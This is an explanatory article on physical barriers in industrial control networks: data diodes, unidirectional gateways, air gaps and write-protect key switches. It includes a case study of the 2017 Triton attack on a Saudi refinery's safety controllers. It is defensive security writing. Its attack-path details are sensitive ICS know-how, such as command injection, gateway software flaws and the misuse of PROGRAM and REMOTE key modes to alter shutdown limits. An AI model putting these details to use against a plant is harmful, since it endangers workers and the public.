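# Data diodes, write-protect switches and air gaps in safety-critical control networks

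## What is a safety-critical control network, and what does it mean to isolate one?

A control network is the set of computers, controllers and links that run a physical process such as a reactor, a turbine or a refinery. It is safety-critical when a wrong command on it could injure people or release something dangerous. Some operators isolate such a network by putting a physical barrier between it and every outside network, so that no remote command can reach it from those networks. The barrier may be a data diode, which carries data in one direction only; an air gap, which is the lack of any network connection; or a hardware write-protect switch, which blocks changes to a device's program. Data diodes are used mostly in nuclear power plants and in government networks that handle classified information, according to *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*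 (Story and den Besten, 2026).

Early control networks hardly needed a barrier. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the first systems stood alone and ran proprietary protocols on specialised hardware, but cheap Ethernet, internet protocols and wireless devices have since replaced much of that equipment. Plants are now far less isolated, and barriers deliberately restore some of that isolation.

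### One plant, from the sensor to the business network

In a power station that burns gas to raise steam, a sensor on the boiler measures the steam pressure and sends the reading to a controller, a small rugged computer in a cabinet nearby. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the pressure the operators have chosen (say 100 bar), and sends a command to an actuator, here the fuel valve. If the pressure is low, the valve opens a little, and the next reading shows whether that was enough. Engineers call this a control loop. It runs without human intervention, in cycles that last from milliseconds to minutes.

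A station has many such loops. A control server oversees them, sending set points to the controllers and collecting their data. Operators watch and adjust the process on a screen called the human-machine interface. The same local network usually also includes a data historian, which is a database that logs the readings, and an engineering workstation, where engineers write the controllers' programs. The workstation is much more useful to an intruder than the operator screen, because it can be used to change how a controller responds to a reading as well as its set point.

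The business network, which handles email, invoices and web browsing, sits outside the control system. NIST notes that many modern plants connect the two so that managers can see production. The business network also connects to the internet, so unless something interrupts these connections, a continuous path runs from the internet to the fuel valve.

The safety system runs alongside the control loop, and its only job is to shut the boiler down when the pressure passes a fixed limit (say 115 bar), whatever the controller is doing. It has its own pressure sensor, logic unit and way of cutting off the gas. An intruder who took over the control server and raised the pressure setting to 130 bar would cause a shutdown and a day of lost production. The intruder would have to defeat the safety system too in order to burst the boiler.

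That reasoning holds only while the two systems are separate. NIST describes the traditional safety system as standing alone, with an air gap between it and the rest of the control system. Some newer products combine control and safety, partly so that the safety system can pass information to the control side. This lets operators see the safety system's data, but it also creates a link between the two systems that did not exist before.

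### Why a link for reading can also carry commands

Plenty of people outside the control room have good reasons to want its data. The grid's control centre has to match the station's output to demand. The turbine's maker would like the vibration readings, to catch a worn bearing before it fails. Accountants need the metered output and regulators need operating records. Chan and Zhou (2022), in *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid*, add that a power company can combine plant readings with data from elsewhere on the grid to plan capacity, find faults and predict which equipment will need repair. (SCADA, or supervisory control and data acquisition, is the kind of control network that covers a wide area, such as a grid or a pipeline.)

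Almost none of these people need to send anything to the boiler, but an ordinary network link carries traffic both ways. To fetch a pressure reading, a computer on the business network sends a request, and a machine in the plant answers it. Even a plant machine that only pushes data out needs replies, because TCP, the protocol under most such traffic, opens each connection with a three-message handshake and then requires acknowledgements. The link therefore needs an inbound channel, and a channel that can carry a request to report the pressure can also carry an order to raise it. In Modbus, a common control protocol, a code number in the message distinguishes reading a value from writing one.

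Many controllers would obey the order. Chan and Zhou explain that most older SCADA systems cannot check who sent a command because their designers relied on isolation and obscurity. They cite experiments in which researchers used off-the-shelf software to inject false commands into such systems, in some cases tripping a circuit breaker. In a few of these cases, the breaker reported that it had opened, but the master station did nothing because it had never given the order.

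The owner also cannot easily fix the controllers' security weaknesses. Older controllers lack the computing power for cryptography. Controllers also stay in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, compared with three to five for an office computer, and NIST points out that a software update may have to wait for testing and for an outage planned days or weeks ahead. A plant that cannot soon replace weak controllers therefore has to control access to the network they run on.

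### The barriers, and how a firewall differs

The usual guard is a firewall, a device that inspects traffic between two networks and passes or blocks it according to a list of rules. At the power station, the rules might let the historian send its readings out and block nearly everything else. This works for most purposes, but the rules are software on a computer that an attacker can reach. An intruder could use a flaw in the firewall's own code to take it over and rewrite the rules, which is why Story and den Besten don't count a firewall as a data diode, however strict its settings. They argue that software defences make an attack harder without ruling it out, and that AI is speeding up the discovery of unpatched flaws. People also set firewalls up wrongly.

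A data diode is a hardware link that can physically carry data in only one direction. It is usually an optical fibre with a light source at the sending end and only a light detector at the receiving end. An intruder who completely controls the receiving computer still cannot send anything back through the fibre, because the hardware fixes the direction and there is no list of rules to edit.

A bare diode is awkward to use because TCP requires replies, which the diode cannot carry. A unidirectional gateway solves this by adding software on each side. In the design that Chan and Zhou describe, a proxy program on the plant side stands in for the business computer. It completes the handshake, acknowledges the data and sends it over the one-way link. A second proxy on the far side stands in for the plant machine and passes the data on.

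The terms are used loosely, and NIST's glossary entry *Data Diode* gives "unidirectional gateway" as another name for the diode itself. The gateway and the diode are worth distinguishing because only the diode, the hardware in the middle, supports the one-way guarantee. The proxies are programs and can have flaws like any others. Someone who took control of the outer proxy could feed the business network false readings, which might do real damage to the business, but still couldn't send a command to the boiler through the gateway.

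An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a system and other networks. In theory, nobody can hack a device they cannot communicate with, but Story and den Besten observe that in practice people need to exchange some data with most devices, so somebody carries it across on a USB drive.

Hardware write-protect is a switch, key or jumper (a small removable bridge between two metal pins) on the device itself that can block changes to the device's program or settings. The network can stay connected and operators can keep monitoring the controller from their screens, but nobody can load a new program until someone walks to the cabinet and turns the key. On a firewall, the same permission would be a line in a configuration file that anyone with administrator access could change from anywhere. The switch must act on the circuit itself, because if software reads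 the switch's position and decides whether to allow a change, the protection is only as reliable as that software. Write-protect also guards only the program and settings, so a command that the program already accepts, such as an order to open a valve, may still get through.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has proposed a test that separates these devices from firewalls. In one stage of the analysis described in its draft guide, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (June 2026), the plant's owner must assume that an attacker who gains access to a system immediately compromises its functions. The owner therefore considers only whether the attacker can get access, regardless of skill. Any extra measure the owner then adds to deny access must work without action by staff or by a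 digital system. The NRC gives a data diode as an example. A firewall fails the test because it is a digital system that has to make the right decision about every message.

### Keeping secrets in, or keeping commands out

An operator can install a diode facing either way, and the two directions protect different things.

Military and intelligence agencies often point it inward, so that data flows from a less secret network into a more secret one and nothing comes out. The theory behind this is the Bell-LaPadula model, a formal model of secrecy. The power station points its diode outward, and the theory there is the Biba model, which deals with integrity, meaning that nobody without authority has altered the data or the programs. Each comes down to one line:

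- Bell-LaPadula: information must never flow from a more secret system to a less secret one.
- Biba: information must never flow from a less trusted system to a more trusted one.

Bell-LaPadula allows data to flow from A to B only if S(A) ≤ S(B), where S is a system's secrecy level. Biba reverses the inequality and applies it to the integrity level I, so a flow is allowed only if I(A) ≥ I(B). The control network has high integrity because people's safety depends on it, and the business network has low integrity because its users routinely open email attachments. Biba therefore allows data to flow from the control network to the business network, but not in the other direction.

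Each rule still provides protection after an attack has partly succeeded. Malware can enter a secret network quite easily through an inward diode, but Story and den Besten write that secrecy survives even if an attacker has compromised the system, because the stolen files have no way out. With an outward diode, an attacker may control the business network completely, but the plant keeps its integrity because nothing from the business network can reach it over that link.

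The diode does not stop plant data from leaking. Anyone who breaks into the business network can read the pressures, the output and whatever else the historian sends across. Operators accept this because knowing the boiler's pressure doesn't let anyone change it, though a detailed record of how the plant behaves would help someone attack it by another route. Installing the diode backwards would be far worse, because it would let commands in and block the readings from going out.

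The outward diode also blocks useful instructions. If the turbine's maker studies the data and concludes that the operators should reduce the load, someone has to tell them. Chan and Zhou assume this in their version of the scheme, where people relay feedback to the plant.

### Five ways to reach a device

The attacks described so far use wired links, one of five attack pathways to a digital device that the NRC names. The other four are physical access, wireless links, portable media or devices, and the supply chain. The 2026 draft treats the supply chain separately because an attacker there can alter equipment before the plant receives it, possibly through a pathway that the plant has closed on its own site.

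Applied to the power station, the definitions of the barriers give the following result.

| Pathway | Outward data diode or unidirectional gateway | Air gap | Hardware write-protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired links | Closes the link it sits on | Closed | Blocks program changes; ordinary commands may pass |
| Wireless links | Open | Closed, if no device contains a working radio | Blocks program changes; ordinary commands may pass |
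| Portable media or devices | Open | Open | Blocks program changes while the switch is set |
| Physical access | Open | Open | Open to anyone who can reach the switch |
| Supply chain | Open | Open | Open |

The diode has the narrowest scope. According to the NRC, a one-way link eliminates access to the plant's wired networks from remote or adjacent ones. For wireless, the agency's example is an outright ban within critical systems. Even on a wired network, a diode protects only the connection where it is installed. NIST mentions that remote sites in SCADA systems often have a separate modem or network line for diagnosis and repair, and a diode on the main link has no effect on that second line.

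The NRC wrote in a 2022 draft of Regulatory Guide 5.71, its guide for existing reactors, that a data diode alone does not give adequate protection because an attacker can bypass it through the supply chain, portable media, wireless links or physical access.

The same draft says that an air gap greatly improves a system's security, but warns that a standalone system is still vulnerable to infected media and to diagnostic equipment that technicians plug in. It adds that a system is no longer standalone once somebody adds a device with a communication feature, perhaps without noticing. Owners should therefore protect standalone systems as diligently as connected ones.

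The nuclear industry also treats removable media as a separate problem. NEI's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, a page from the American nuclear trade association, describes virus scans and limits on the use of thumb drives and laptops. It concludes that plants are well protected from attacks like Stuxnet, the malware that spread on portable media, though this is the industry's judgement of itself. The protection it describes comes from scanning and from staff who follow procedures, neither of which is a physical barrier.

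## How does a data diode let data out and nothing in?

A data diode is a modified fibre-optic link that carries data in only one direction. Each end of a normal link has a transmit port, with a laser or light-emitting diode behind it, and a receive port, with a sensor that turns light into electric current. Two fibres join the ends, one for each direction. Leaving out one of them is most of what it takes to make a data diode. Stevens (1999), in *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, written for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO), called the missing cable the essential part of the device.

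At the power station with the boiler, the sending end is on the plant side. The historian sends a pressure reading of 101 bar to a computer beside it, which puts the reading into a packet, a small block of data with an address on the front. The transmit port turns the packet's ones and zeros into pulses of light. These travel down the fibre to a sensor on the business side, which turns them back into electrical pulses. A second computer then rebuilds the packet and stores the reading.

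An intruder who controls the second computer can make its port try to send an order back, but no fibre leaves that port. The only fibre that reaches the computer ends in a sensor, which emits no light. This one-way property means that nothing done on the receiving side can affect the sending side through that link.

According to Stevens, the one-way flow depends on two conditions: no fibre runs from the receiver's light source to the sender's sensor, and nobody has replaced the receiver's sensor with a part that can also emit light. Anyone can check the cabling by eye, and Stevens thought the sensor would be easy to check too. He ruled out transceivers (the units that hold the light source and the sensor) that send and receive through the same fibre.

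Manufacturers vary the design. The security company OPSWAT modifies the transceivers so that the sending unit can only transmit and the receiving unit can only receive. A second cable plugged in by mistake should therefore carry nothing (Fernández Otero, 2024, *Security Target OPSWAT NetWall Optical Diode*). The defence company BAE Systems sells a separate box that works as a one-way repeater. It takes in light at one port and sends it out at another, and the electronics in between pass signals only in that direction.

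### Ports that refuse to send in the dark

An ordinary network port sends data only when it detects incoming light, which indicates that another device is connected. Removing the return fibre cuts off that light, so the port won't send.

The sender's transceiver needed a carrier signal at its receive port, so Stevens added a third transceiver solely to supply one. He could have modified the sender's transceiver to work without the signal, but buying another was cheaper and let him use only off-the-shelf parts.

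Story and den Besten used a simpler fix from an open-source project. They ran the sender's outgoing light into a splitter, a passive part that divides the light between two fibres. One fibre went to the receiver. The other looped back to the sender's receive port, which detected light and behaved as if it were connected to another device. Without the loop, no data would move, because autonegotiation, the exchange in which two Ethernet ports set how they will communicate, would fail. Story and den Besten then covered the receiver's unused transmit port with electrical tape. The parts cost about $70.

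Both fixes leave a working sensor on the plant side, which is harmless as long as it receives light only from the plant's own equipment. But if a technician later ran a fibre to it from the receiver's transmit port, perhaps trying to repair a link that looked half-finished, the connection would become two-way again. Stevens therefore wanted the diode physically protected against rewiring or bypassing.

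### Where the device came from

Stevens traced the idea to a 1988 paper by Fred Cohen, who called the device a digital diode. Much of the early engineering was Australian. According to DST Group (formerly DSTO), Mark Anderson was the principal inventor of the one-way system Starlight in 1992, and the organisation licensed it to the company Tenix in 1996. BAE Systems now sells the product range.

Stevens and a colleague reported on an optical diode at DSTO in 1995. It monitored two-way traffic on the less secret network and copied the relevant data across, so the machines on that network could keep using their normal protocols. The 1999 design replaced this monitoring with a program that deliberately sent the data.

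In the United States, a similar device came out of arms control. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-way network link keeps systems secure* describes how Curt Nilsen, a Sandia manager, wanted to share unclassified monitoring data with people on both classified and unclassified computers. He used a light-emitting diode facing a photodetector.

Most of this work aimed to keep secrets in, but Stevens also proposed reversing the diode to protect the sender. His example was a bank that copies selected records from a tightly controlled system to one that staff and customers can read. Nothing the readers do to the copy can alter the original. He also noted that only the sending system controls what crosses, since nobody on the receiving side can request anything.

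### How data crosses without replies

Since TCP can't work without acknowledgements, diodes use a simpler protocol called UDP, which sends packets without confirming that they arrived. But before a computer sends its first packet on a local network, it normally broadcasts a request to find which machine has the address it wants, then waits for a reply, which can't come back through a diode. Story and den Besten therefore had to enter the receiver's address by hand for some programs, while others could broadcast to every machine on the link.

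Stevens's own software sent each file or email between two small packets. The first identified the data and gave its length, destination and serial number, and the second marked the end. The receiving computer logged everything that arrived, and a program checked the log for gaps in the serial numbers. If a number was missing, a person had to ask someone on the sending side to send that item again. Stevens insisted that this request should not travel electronically, because an electronic route for it would itself be a channel back to the sender.

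That works for files and email, but most industrial software expects a live conversation. Commercial gateways supply one on each side. Waterfall Security Solutions' *Waterfall Unidirectional Security Gateway WF-500 V2 Security Target* (2023) sets out the sequence for one widely sold kind of product:

1. A computer on the plant side, which Waterfall calls an agent host, collects data from the plant's servers in whatever protocol they use.
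2. It translates the data into Waterfall's own protocol and passes it by ordinary Ethernet cable to the transmit module.
3. A laser in the transmit module sends the data down a single fibre to a photoelectric cell in the receive module.
4. The receive module passes the data by Ethernet to a second agent host, on the business side, which translates it back.
5. The second host delivers the data to the business servers in a protocol they understand.

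Only the third step needs a diode. Software on fairly normal computers handles the other steps and supports file transfer, email, Modbus and several historian products.

With Modbus, the plant-side host might read the pressure from the boiler's controller once a second, as an operator's screen would, and send each reading across the one-way link. The business-side host stores the latest reading. When an accountant's computer requests the pressure, this host returns the stored reading without forwarding the request. In Chan and Zhou's version of the scheme, the outer proxy never passes the business computer's messages to the one-way link.

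Gateways copy whole databases by the same means. Ginter (2024), in slides for Waterfall, describes software that keeps real-time copies of plant servers on the business network, so that users query the copies and have no connection to the originals. In Stevens's earlier sketch of how this could work, the sender transmits the full database once and then each change as it happens, and a program on the far side makes the same changes to the copy. Commercial databases usually have copying features, but these mostly need two-way communication, so someone has to write a version that works without replies.

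A lost change is worse than a lost email, because the copy then differs from the original until something corrects it. If the missing entry recorded a pressure of 114 bar, just short of the shutdown limit, an engineer who studied the copy a month later would see nothing unusual about that day.

### Making up for lost packets

Because the receiver cannot ask for a missing packet, the sender has to limit losses and send enough extra data to replace the packets that are lost. It can avoid some losses by sending slowly enough for the receiver to keep up. For the rest, it can repeat everything or use forward error correction, which adds repair packets calculated from the original data.

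A simple form of forward error correction works on two packets, A and B. The sender compares them bit by bit and makes a third packet, C, with a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match. If A is lost, the receiver can work it out from B and C. More elaborate codes do the same for large groups. With a good code, a sender can add two repair packets to every 100 data packets, and the receiver can rebuild the group from any 100 of the 102.

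Suppose the historian has to send a one-gigabyte archive in packets of 1,400 bytes each. That makes about 714,000 packets. Suppose also that the link loses 1 packet in 10,000, and that each loss is independent of the others. Then about 71 packets go missing, and the chance that the whole file arrives is

(1 − 1/10,000)^714,000 ≈ 1 in 10^31.

If the sender transmits everything twice, a piece of the file is missing only when both copies are lost, which happens 1 time in 100 million. Across 714,000 packets, the expected number of missing pieces falls from 71 to about 0.007, and the chance of receiving a complete file rises to about 99.3%. Sending everything twice halves the link's usable capacity.

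Forward error correction is more reliable and adds less traffic. The sender adds two repair packets to every 100 data packets, which increases traffic by 2%, and the receiver can recover the whole group unless three or more of its 102 packets are lost. Fewer than 2 groups in 10 million lose that many. The archive has about 7,140 groups, so the chance of receiving the complete file is about 99.9%.

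These results assume that packets are lost independently. Suppose instead that the same 71 losses came in a single run of neighbouring packets, and that such a run struck at random, once per archive on average. About 37% of archives would then arrive intact even with no protection, because no run would hit them. But the two repair packets per 100 would be almost useless, since one run can wipe out most of a group. Sending each packet twice in immediate succession would also fail, because both copies would usually fall within the same run, so the sender would have to delay the second copy.

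### Tests on a home-made diode

Story and den Besten measured which kind of loss occurs. They sent one gigabit of random data (125 megabytes, an eighth of the archive above) through their $70 diode between two small Linux PCs. Then they compared checksums, short codes computed from the data, to see whether the file had arrived intact. They did this 10,000 times for most of the settings they tried, and also ran some of the tests on a pair of Mac minis.

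They also wrote a minimal test program that recorded which packets went missing. The fibre rarely caused the losses. On Linux, 99.99% of the lost packets had reached the receiving computer, which discarded them because the receiving program was too slow to collect them. The remaining losses came to about one packet in 50 million.

Packets can be lost because the operating system holds them in a small buffer until the receiving program picks them up. The default buffer on Linux holds 213 kilobytes, which a stream of one gigabit per second would fill in less than two milliseconds. If the program pauses for longer than that, perhaps to write to the disk, the buffer overflows and the system discards whatever arrives next. Losses therefore come in clusters. On the Macs, each of the three failed transfers with the larger buffer lost between 13 and 80 packets in a row. Even the rare unexplained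 losses on Linux, of up to 109 packets in a transfer, were clustered. The worked example's assumption that losses are independent therefore doesn't hold for this equipment.

A slow program caused the loss, so speeding the program up could remove most of it. It helped to have one thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the others) read from the network while a second thread wrote the data out. On Linux, larger packets also helped, because the program had fewer to handle. At full speed and with the default buffer, 9.85% of transfers succeeded with 1,472 bytes in each packet, compared with 99.95% with 65,507 bytes.

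Stevens cites a similar finding by DSTO researchers from 1998. In their tests, bigger buffers and a higher priority for the receiving program let a diode run at up to 98% of a 10-megabit link's capacity without loss. Such changes can require administrator rights, so Story and den Besten looked for settings that any program could use.

One test result goes against Stevens's advice to slow down the sender if the receiver can't keep up. When a single thread did both reading and writing, 99.61% of transfers succeeded at full speed but only 32.62% at half a gigabit per second. Slower sending did help when separate threads did the reading and writing. A plant engineer who reduces the rate to be safe should therefore test whether it helps.

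The paper then compares four programs for sending data one way. Netcat is a basic networking tool with no protection against loss. UDPcast and lidi, which comes from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, both use forward error correction. Pydiode, the authors' own program, sends data in chunks of 100 packets, then sends each chunk again, so it can survive the loss of 100 packets in a row. At the end it sends a checksum so the receiver can tell whether the file is complete. The table gives the results on Linux.

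| Program | An unreliable setting | Fastest setting with no failures | Time at that setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | 93.89% succeeded (no settings to adjust) | None | – |
| UDPcast | 96.63% with 8 repair packets per 128 and no rate limit | 32 repair packets per 128, at 750 megabits per second | 3.98 seconds |
| lidi | 99.29% with 2% repair data | 50% repair data | 1.61 seconds |
| pydiode | 99.62% with one copy and no rate limit | Two copies, no rate limit | 2.35 seconds |

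With 2% repair data, which was ample in the worked example with independent losses, 71 of lidi's 10,000 transfers failed, and a few still failed with 25%. Forward error correction was unnecessary if the receiver was quick enough. The bare test program, which had no protection, got every file through at half a gigabit per second.

Some of the failures would cause problems in a plant. When a lidi transfer failed, the receiving program never finished and had to be stopped after a minute. In one trial the UDPcast receiver waited for hours, apparently because it had missed the opening packet. The sender can't detect such a failure, so someone outside would have to notice that the copy of the boiler's pressure had stopped changing.

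By the usual statistical rule, a setting with no failures in 10,000 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a plant that sent one file of this size every minute would make more than 500,000 transfers a year and have about 150 failures. The tests covered only two kinds of computer, one of which kept crashing during very long transfers, and the testers were comparing their own program with other people's. The results could not be compared with commercial gateways because the vendors publish no reliability figures.

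None of these losses weakens the barrier. If the receiver drops packets, the outside copy of the data is incomplete, but the plant is unaffected.

### What a certificate covers

Many commercial diodes carry a certificate under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The manufacturer writes a document called a security target, which lists the threats the product should resist, the conditions it needs and the parts under evaluation. Independent evaluators then check those claims. Evaluation assurance levels (EALs) run from 1 to 7, and a higher level means a more thorough examination, whatever the product does.

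Data diodes can reach EAL 7, the top evaluation level, because there is so little to examine. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Tenix Interactive Link Data Diode Device* (2005) describes how a commercial laboratory and the US National Security Agency (NSA) evaluated the Tenix diode at that level. The laboratory reran all of the manufacturer's tests and saw no need to add functional tests because the device was so simple. The NSA studied the design down to the circuit diagrams and tried to break it. The device passed after the evaluators considered a malicious program on the secret network trying to send data out, tampering during delivery, data sent in to alter the device, and a hardware fault that might open a path back.

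The result holds only if the diode is the only connection between the two networks, the people who install and use it are authorised and follow the instructions, and the site prevents anyone from picking up stray electromagnetic emissions. The first condition is easy to break for convenience. Story and den Besten connected their two PCs with a normal two-way cable as well as the diode, so that one could control the other during the tests. That was sensible in a laboratory, but in a plant the cable would have made the diode pointless.

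The evaluators did not examine the software that the Tenix diode needs on both sides to move any useful data. They also did not check whether someone on the sending network could corrupt data on the receiving network or disable that network.

How much that second gap matters depends on which way the diode faces. The evaluators assumed a secret network on the receiving side and tested whether anything could leave it. At a power station, the business network is on the receiving side, so the tested property, that signals pass from input to output and never back, protects the plant. Stevens had already argued that assurance of secrecy for the receiver should carry over to integrity for the sender. The untested risk falls on the business network. If the station also installed a diode facing inward, for example to bring in software updates, the untested risk would fall on the plant.

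More recent certificates differ in which parts of the product they cover. Waterfall's security target for its WF-500 gateway claims EAL 4 with a more demanding search for vulnerabilities. It covers only the transmit and receive modules, where the one-way function is entirely in hardware, and excludes both agent hosts and the fibre. OPSWAT's security target is also at EAL 4 with additions, but it covers the programs that send and receive across the fibre, and its list of threats includes an attack in the permitted direction. It excludes the web page that staff use to configure the product and the software that handles industrial protocols. A buyer who knows only that a product is certified can't tell whether anyone examined the programs that run next to the diode.

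### Flaws in the gateway software

In May 2026 the security company Nozomi Networks published several flaws in the agent-host software of Waterfall's WF-500. *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an OS Command* (2026) describes a flaw in a feature for copying MySQL databases. If the feature was on, an attacker with access to the sending host could run code on the receiving host. *Out-of-bounds Read* (2026) describes a separate flaw with the same effect. Waterfall fixed both in new versions.

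Both attacks travel through the diode in the direction it allows, so they don't break the one-way property. They do weaken a secondary benefit that Waterfall described in its security target. The company reasoned that most network attacks need some response from the target, so the lack of a return path also protects the receiving network from many attacks that start on the sending side. This is true of attacks that have to complete a TCP handshake. But the receiving host has to interpret whatever arrives, and an attacker can exploit a bug in how it does so without getting a response.

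Other makers have had the same problem. *CVE-2022-47526*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in version 3.4.3 of the Fox DataDiode that allowed a remote attacker to write files to the downstream computer and so run code there.

If a power station has an outward diode, an attacker would already need to control the sending host, inside the plant, to use a flaw of this kind. The attacker would gain control of a computer on the business network, which is usually easier to break into than the sending host anyway. The same flaw is serious on an inward diode, because someone on the less trusted network could send an attack through the diode and run code on the more trusted network. The attacker still couldn't get stolen secrets out, but wouldn't need a reply to move a valve.

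A flaw on the sending host poses a different risk, because that computer sits on the plant network and has normal two-way connections to the historian and other servers. A third advisory from Nozomi Networks (2026), with the same title as the first, describes a fault that could let someone run commands on a WF-500 host over the network without logging in. Nozomi rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. Arbit, another manufacturer, has also corrected a fault in its diode's sending-side server. An outsider can't reach a sending host through the diode, but someone already on the plant network could reach it, as could anyone on an office network that the plant had connected to the host for easier management. Plants therefore have to patch sending hosts like any other computers, even though the diode itself needs no patches.

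### Software diodes, and diodes with a way back

Some products called data diodes have no physical gap. Isode, a software company, uses the term for an appliance that passes messages in one direction in XML, a common format for structured data, and distinguishes this from low-level hardware such as an optical diode. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's research archive, lists software called Data Diode, which lets an intruder on a network see protected files but not download them.

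Software diodes may be useful. A filter that parses messages can, for example, reject badly formed ones, which an optical diode can't do. But a software diode relies on a program to enforce one-way flow, so it has the same weakness as a firewall.

Another group of products adds a return path to real one-way hardware. In the 1990s the US Naval Research Laboratory designed a system it called a data pump, with a large channel for data in one direction and a small one for acknowledgements in the other. The acknowledgements solve the problem of lost packets by confirming what the receiver has. Stevens described the data diode as the extreme case of a pump, with the capacity of the return channel cut to zero.

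Even a very small return channel introduces security risks. Software on the more trusted side has to read each acknowledgement from the less trusted side, and a malformed one might exploit a flaw in that software. An intruder could also signal to an accomplice inside by varying when the acknowledgements arrive. Designers can limit both risks, but evaluators then have to examine those limits, and Stevens expected a pump to be much harder to evaluate than a diode. Chan and Zhou considered proposals to add a reverse channel to diodes in power grids, and thought it highly uncertain that the modified diodes would keep their advantages over firewalls.

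Waterfall Security Solutions describes its FLIP as a unidirectional gateway whose direction can be physically reversed so that a plant can receive scheduled updates. Data moves only one way at a time, so an outside intruder can't communicate with a machine inside in real time. However, malware hidden in an update could enter while the gateway is set to let data in, then send out its findings once the direction is switched back. While data can flow in, the plant depends on whatever checks its staff have made on the update.

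## Can a physical switch stop a remote change to a safety controller?

A physical switch can stop a remote change to a safety controller if it breaks the circuit that the change needs. A switch that only reports its position to the controller's software gives weaker protection. The difference matters most once an intruder is past the network's outer defenses, because the switch may then be the device's only remaining protection. Attackers got past those defenses in 2017 at a Saudi refinery, where staff had left the keys of several safety controllers in the wrong position.

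### Two designs behind the same key

Suppose the boiler's safety controller has a front-panel key switch with two positions, "run" and "program". The controller stores its program in a memory chip that keeps its contents without power.

In one design, a key switch is placed on the wire that carries the memory chip's write signal, and turning the key to "run" opens the circuit. The processor can still read and run the program, but software can't close the circuit. An intruder who controlled all the software in the controller still couldn't store a new program until someone at the cabinet turned the key.

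In the other design, the key's contacts connect to an input on the processor. When someone tries to load a new program, the firmware (the device's built-in software) checks that input and refuses if the key is at "run". This works while the firmware is intact, but an intruder who takes over the firmware through a flaw can remove the check, and the key's position then has no effect.

The two controllers can have identical front panels, and a maker might call either switch "write-protect". A buyer would need the circuit diagram or a clear answer from the maker to tell the controllers apart.

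Even the circuit-breaking switch protects only the memory it is wired to. A controller also needs working memory, which often holds the running copy of the program. The controller writes to this memory constantly as new pressure readings come in, so a switch can't block those writes without stopping the controller. An intruder who exploits a suitable flaw might therefore alter the running copy, although a restart would reload the original from the protected chip.

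### What the key positions allow

The key switches on real controllers have more than two positions. *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure* (2021), by the industrial security company Dragos, describes the keys on two widely used product lines, Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers and Rockwell's Logix controllers for ordinary machinery. A PLC, or programmable logic controller, is the usual kind of industrial controller.

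| Controller | Key position | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Triconex | RUN | Rejects changes to the program and its values, unless the program itself opens a window for outside changes to values |
| Triconex | REMOTE | Accepts changes to values, but not to the program's logic |
| Triconex | PROGRAM | Accepts changes to both |
| Rockwell Logix | Run | Runs the program and blocks edits to it |
| Rockwell Logix | Remote | Lets engineering software edit the program and switch the controller between modes |
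| Rockwell Logix | Program | Stops the program and allows edits |

Triconex controllers also have a STOP position, which halts the program. The exception in the first row suggests that software enforces the RUN position, because a program couldn't create that exception if the switch physically broke the circuit.

With the switch in the REMOTE position, someone on the network could change values the program uses without changing its logic. If the boiler's shutdown limit of 115 bar is one of those values, they could raise it to 150 bar.

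A key left in PROGRAM is also easier to overlook on a Triconex controller than on the Rockwell controller. On the Rockwell controller, the machinery stops responding to the program, so somebody will soon turn the key back. A Triconex controller can keep protecting the plant in PROGRAM, so nobody would notice from the process that it was unlocked.

### The 2017 attack on a Saudi refinery

Petro Rabigh is a refinery and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea, launched as a joint venture by Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and Japan's Sumitomo Chemical. E&E News reported that a Triconex controller shut down part of the plant on a Saturday in June 2017, although everything seemed to be working normally. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site and took it back to their laboratory but found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted.

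At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline. Engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. This time investigators looked further and found unexpected traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. A Saudi Aramco team then uncovered the malware now known as Triton. The plant stayed down for more than a week.

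CyberScoop's *Trisis has the security world spooked, stumped and searching for answers*, an earlier account based largely on unnamed sources, dates the shutdown to late August. It also reports that technicians at first mistook one of the malicious files for Schneider Electric's own software.

The attackers had got into the company's office computers through a badly configured firewall, and from there they reached the network that held the safety controllers. An outward data diode between the office network and the controllers' network would have blocked this route, provided no other connection bypassed it.

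Triton had compromised at least six controllers, and E&E News reported that the attackers could overwrite only those left in PROGRAM mode. They could have used the malware to change how the safety system behaved in an emergency. The plant handles toxic hydrogen sulphide at high pressure and temperature, so the danger would have been greatest if the attackers had also interfered with the normal controls, which investigators believed they could have done.

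The shutdowns were probably accidental. E&E News's sources thought the attackers wanted to keep their access and wait, and CyberScoop's sources described a configuration mistake. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the malware caused a fault that led to two automatic emergency shutdowns. The refinery therefore found the intruders because its safety controllers responded to a fault by shutting the process down, as designed. No security alarm had caught the attack, and the first shutdown hadn't exposed it.

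The department has charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute over the attack, but the charges are allegations. The department did not name the refinery. Hart Energy reported that the British government said it was in Saudi Arabia, and that others had already identified it as Petro Rabigh.

### Did the malware still need the key?

Triton needed the key in PROGRAM to get into a controller, but not to keep working there.

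ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems, reported in *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018) that the attackers needed unrestricted access to the safety network and that the key had to be in PROGRAM for the malware to deploy. Schneider Electric said in a bulletin, quoted in Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric Offers Additional Details on Triton Malware*, that the injection would have failed with the key in the recommended position.

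The manufacturer had an interest in drawing attention to its customer's key, but other evidence supports its claim. Dragos reached the same conclusion. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, analyzed Triton under the name HatMan. Its report, *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), found that the attackers' software checked whether the key was in the PROGRAM position before it tried to load anything.

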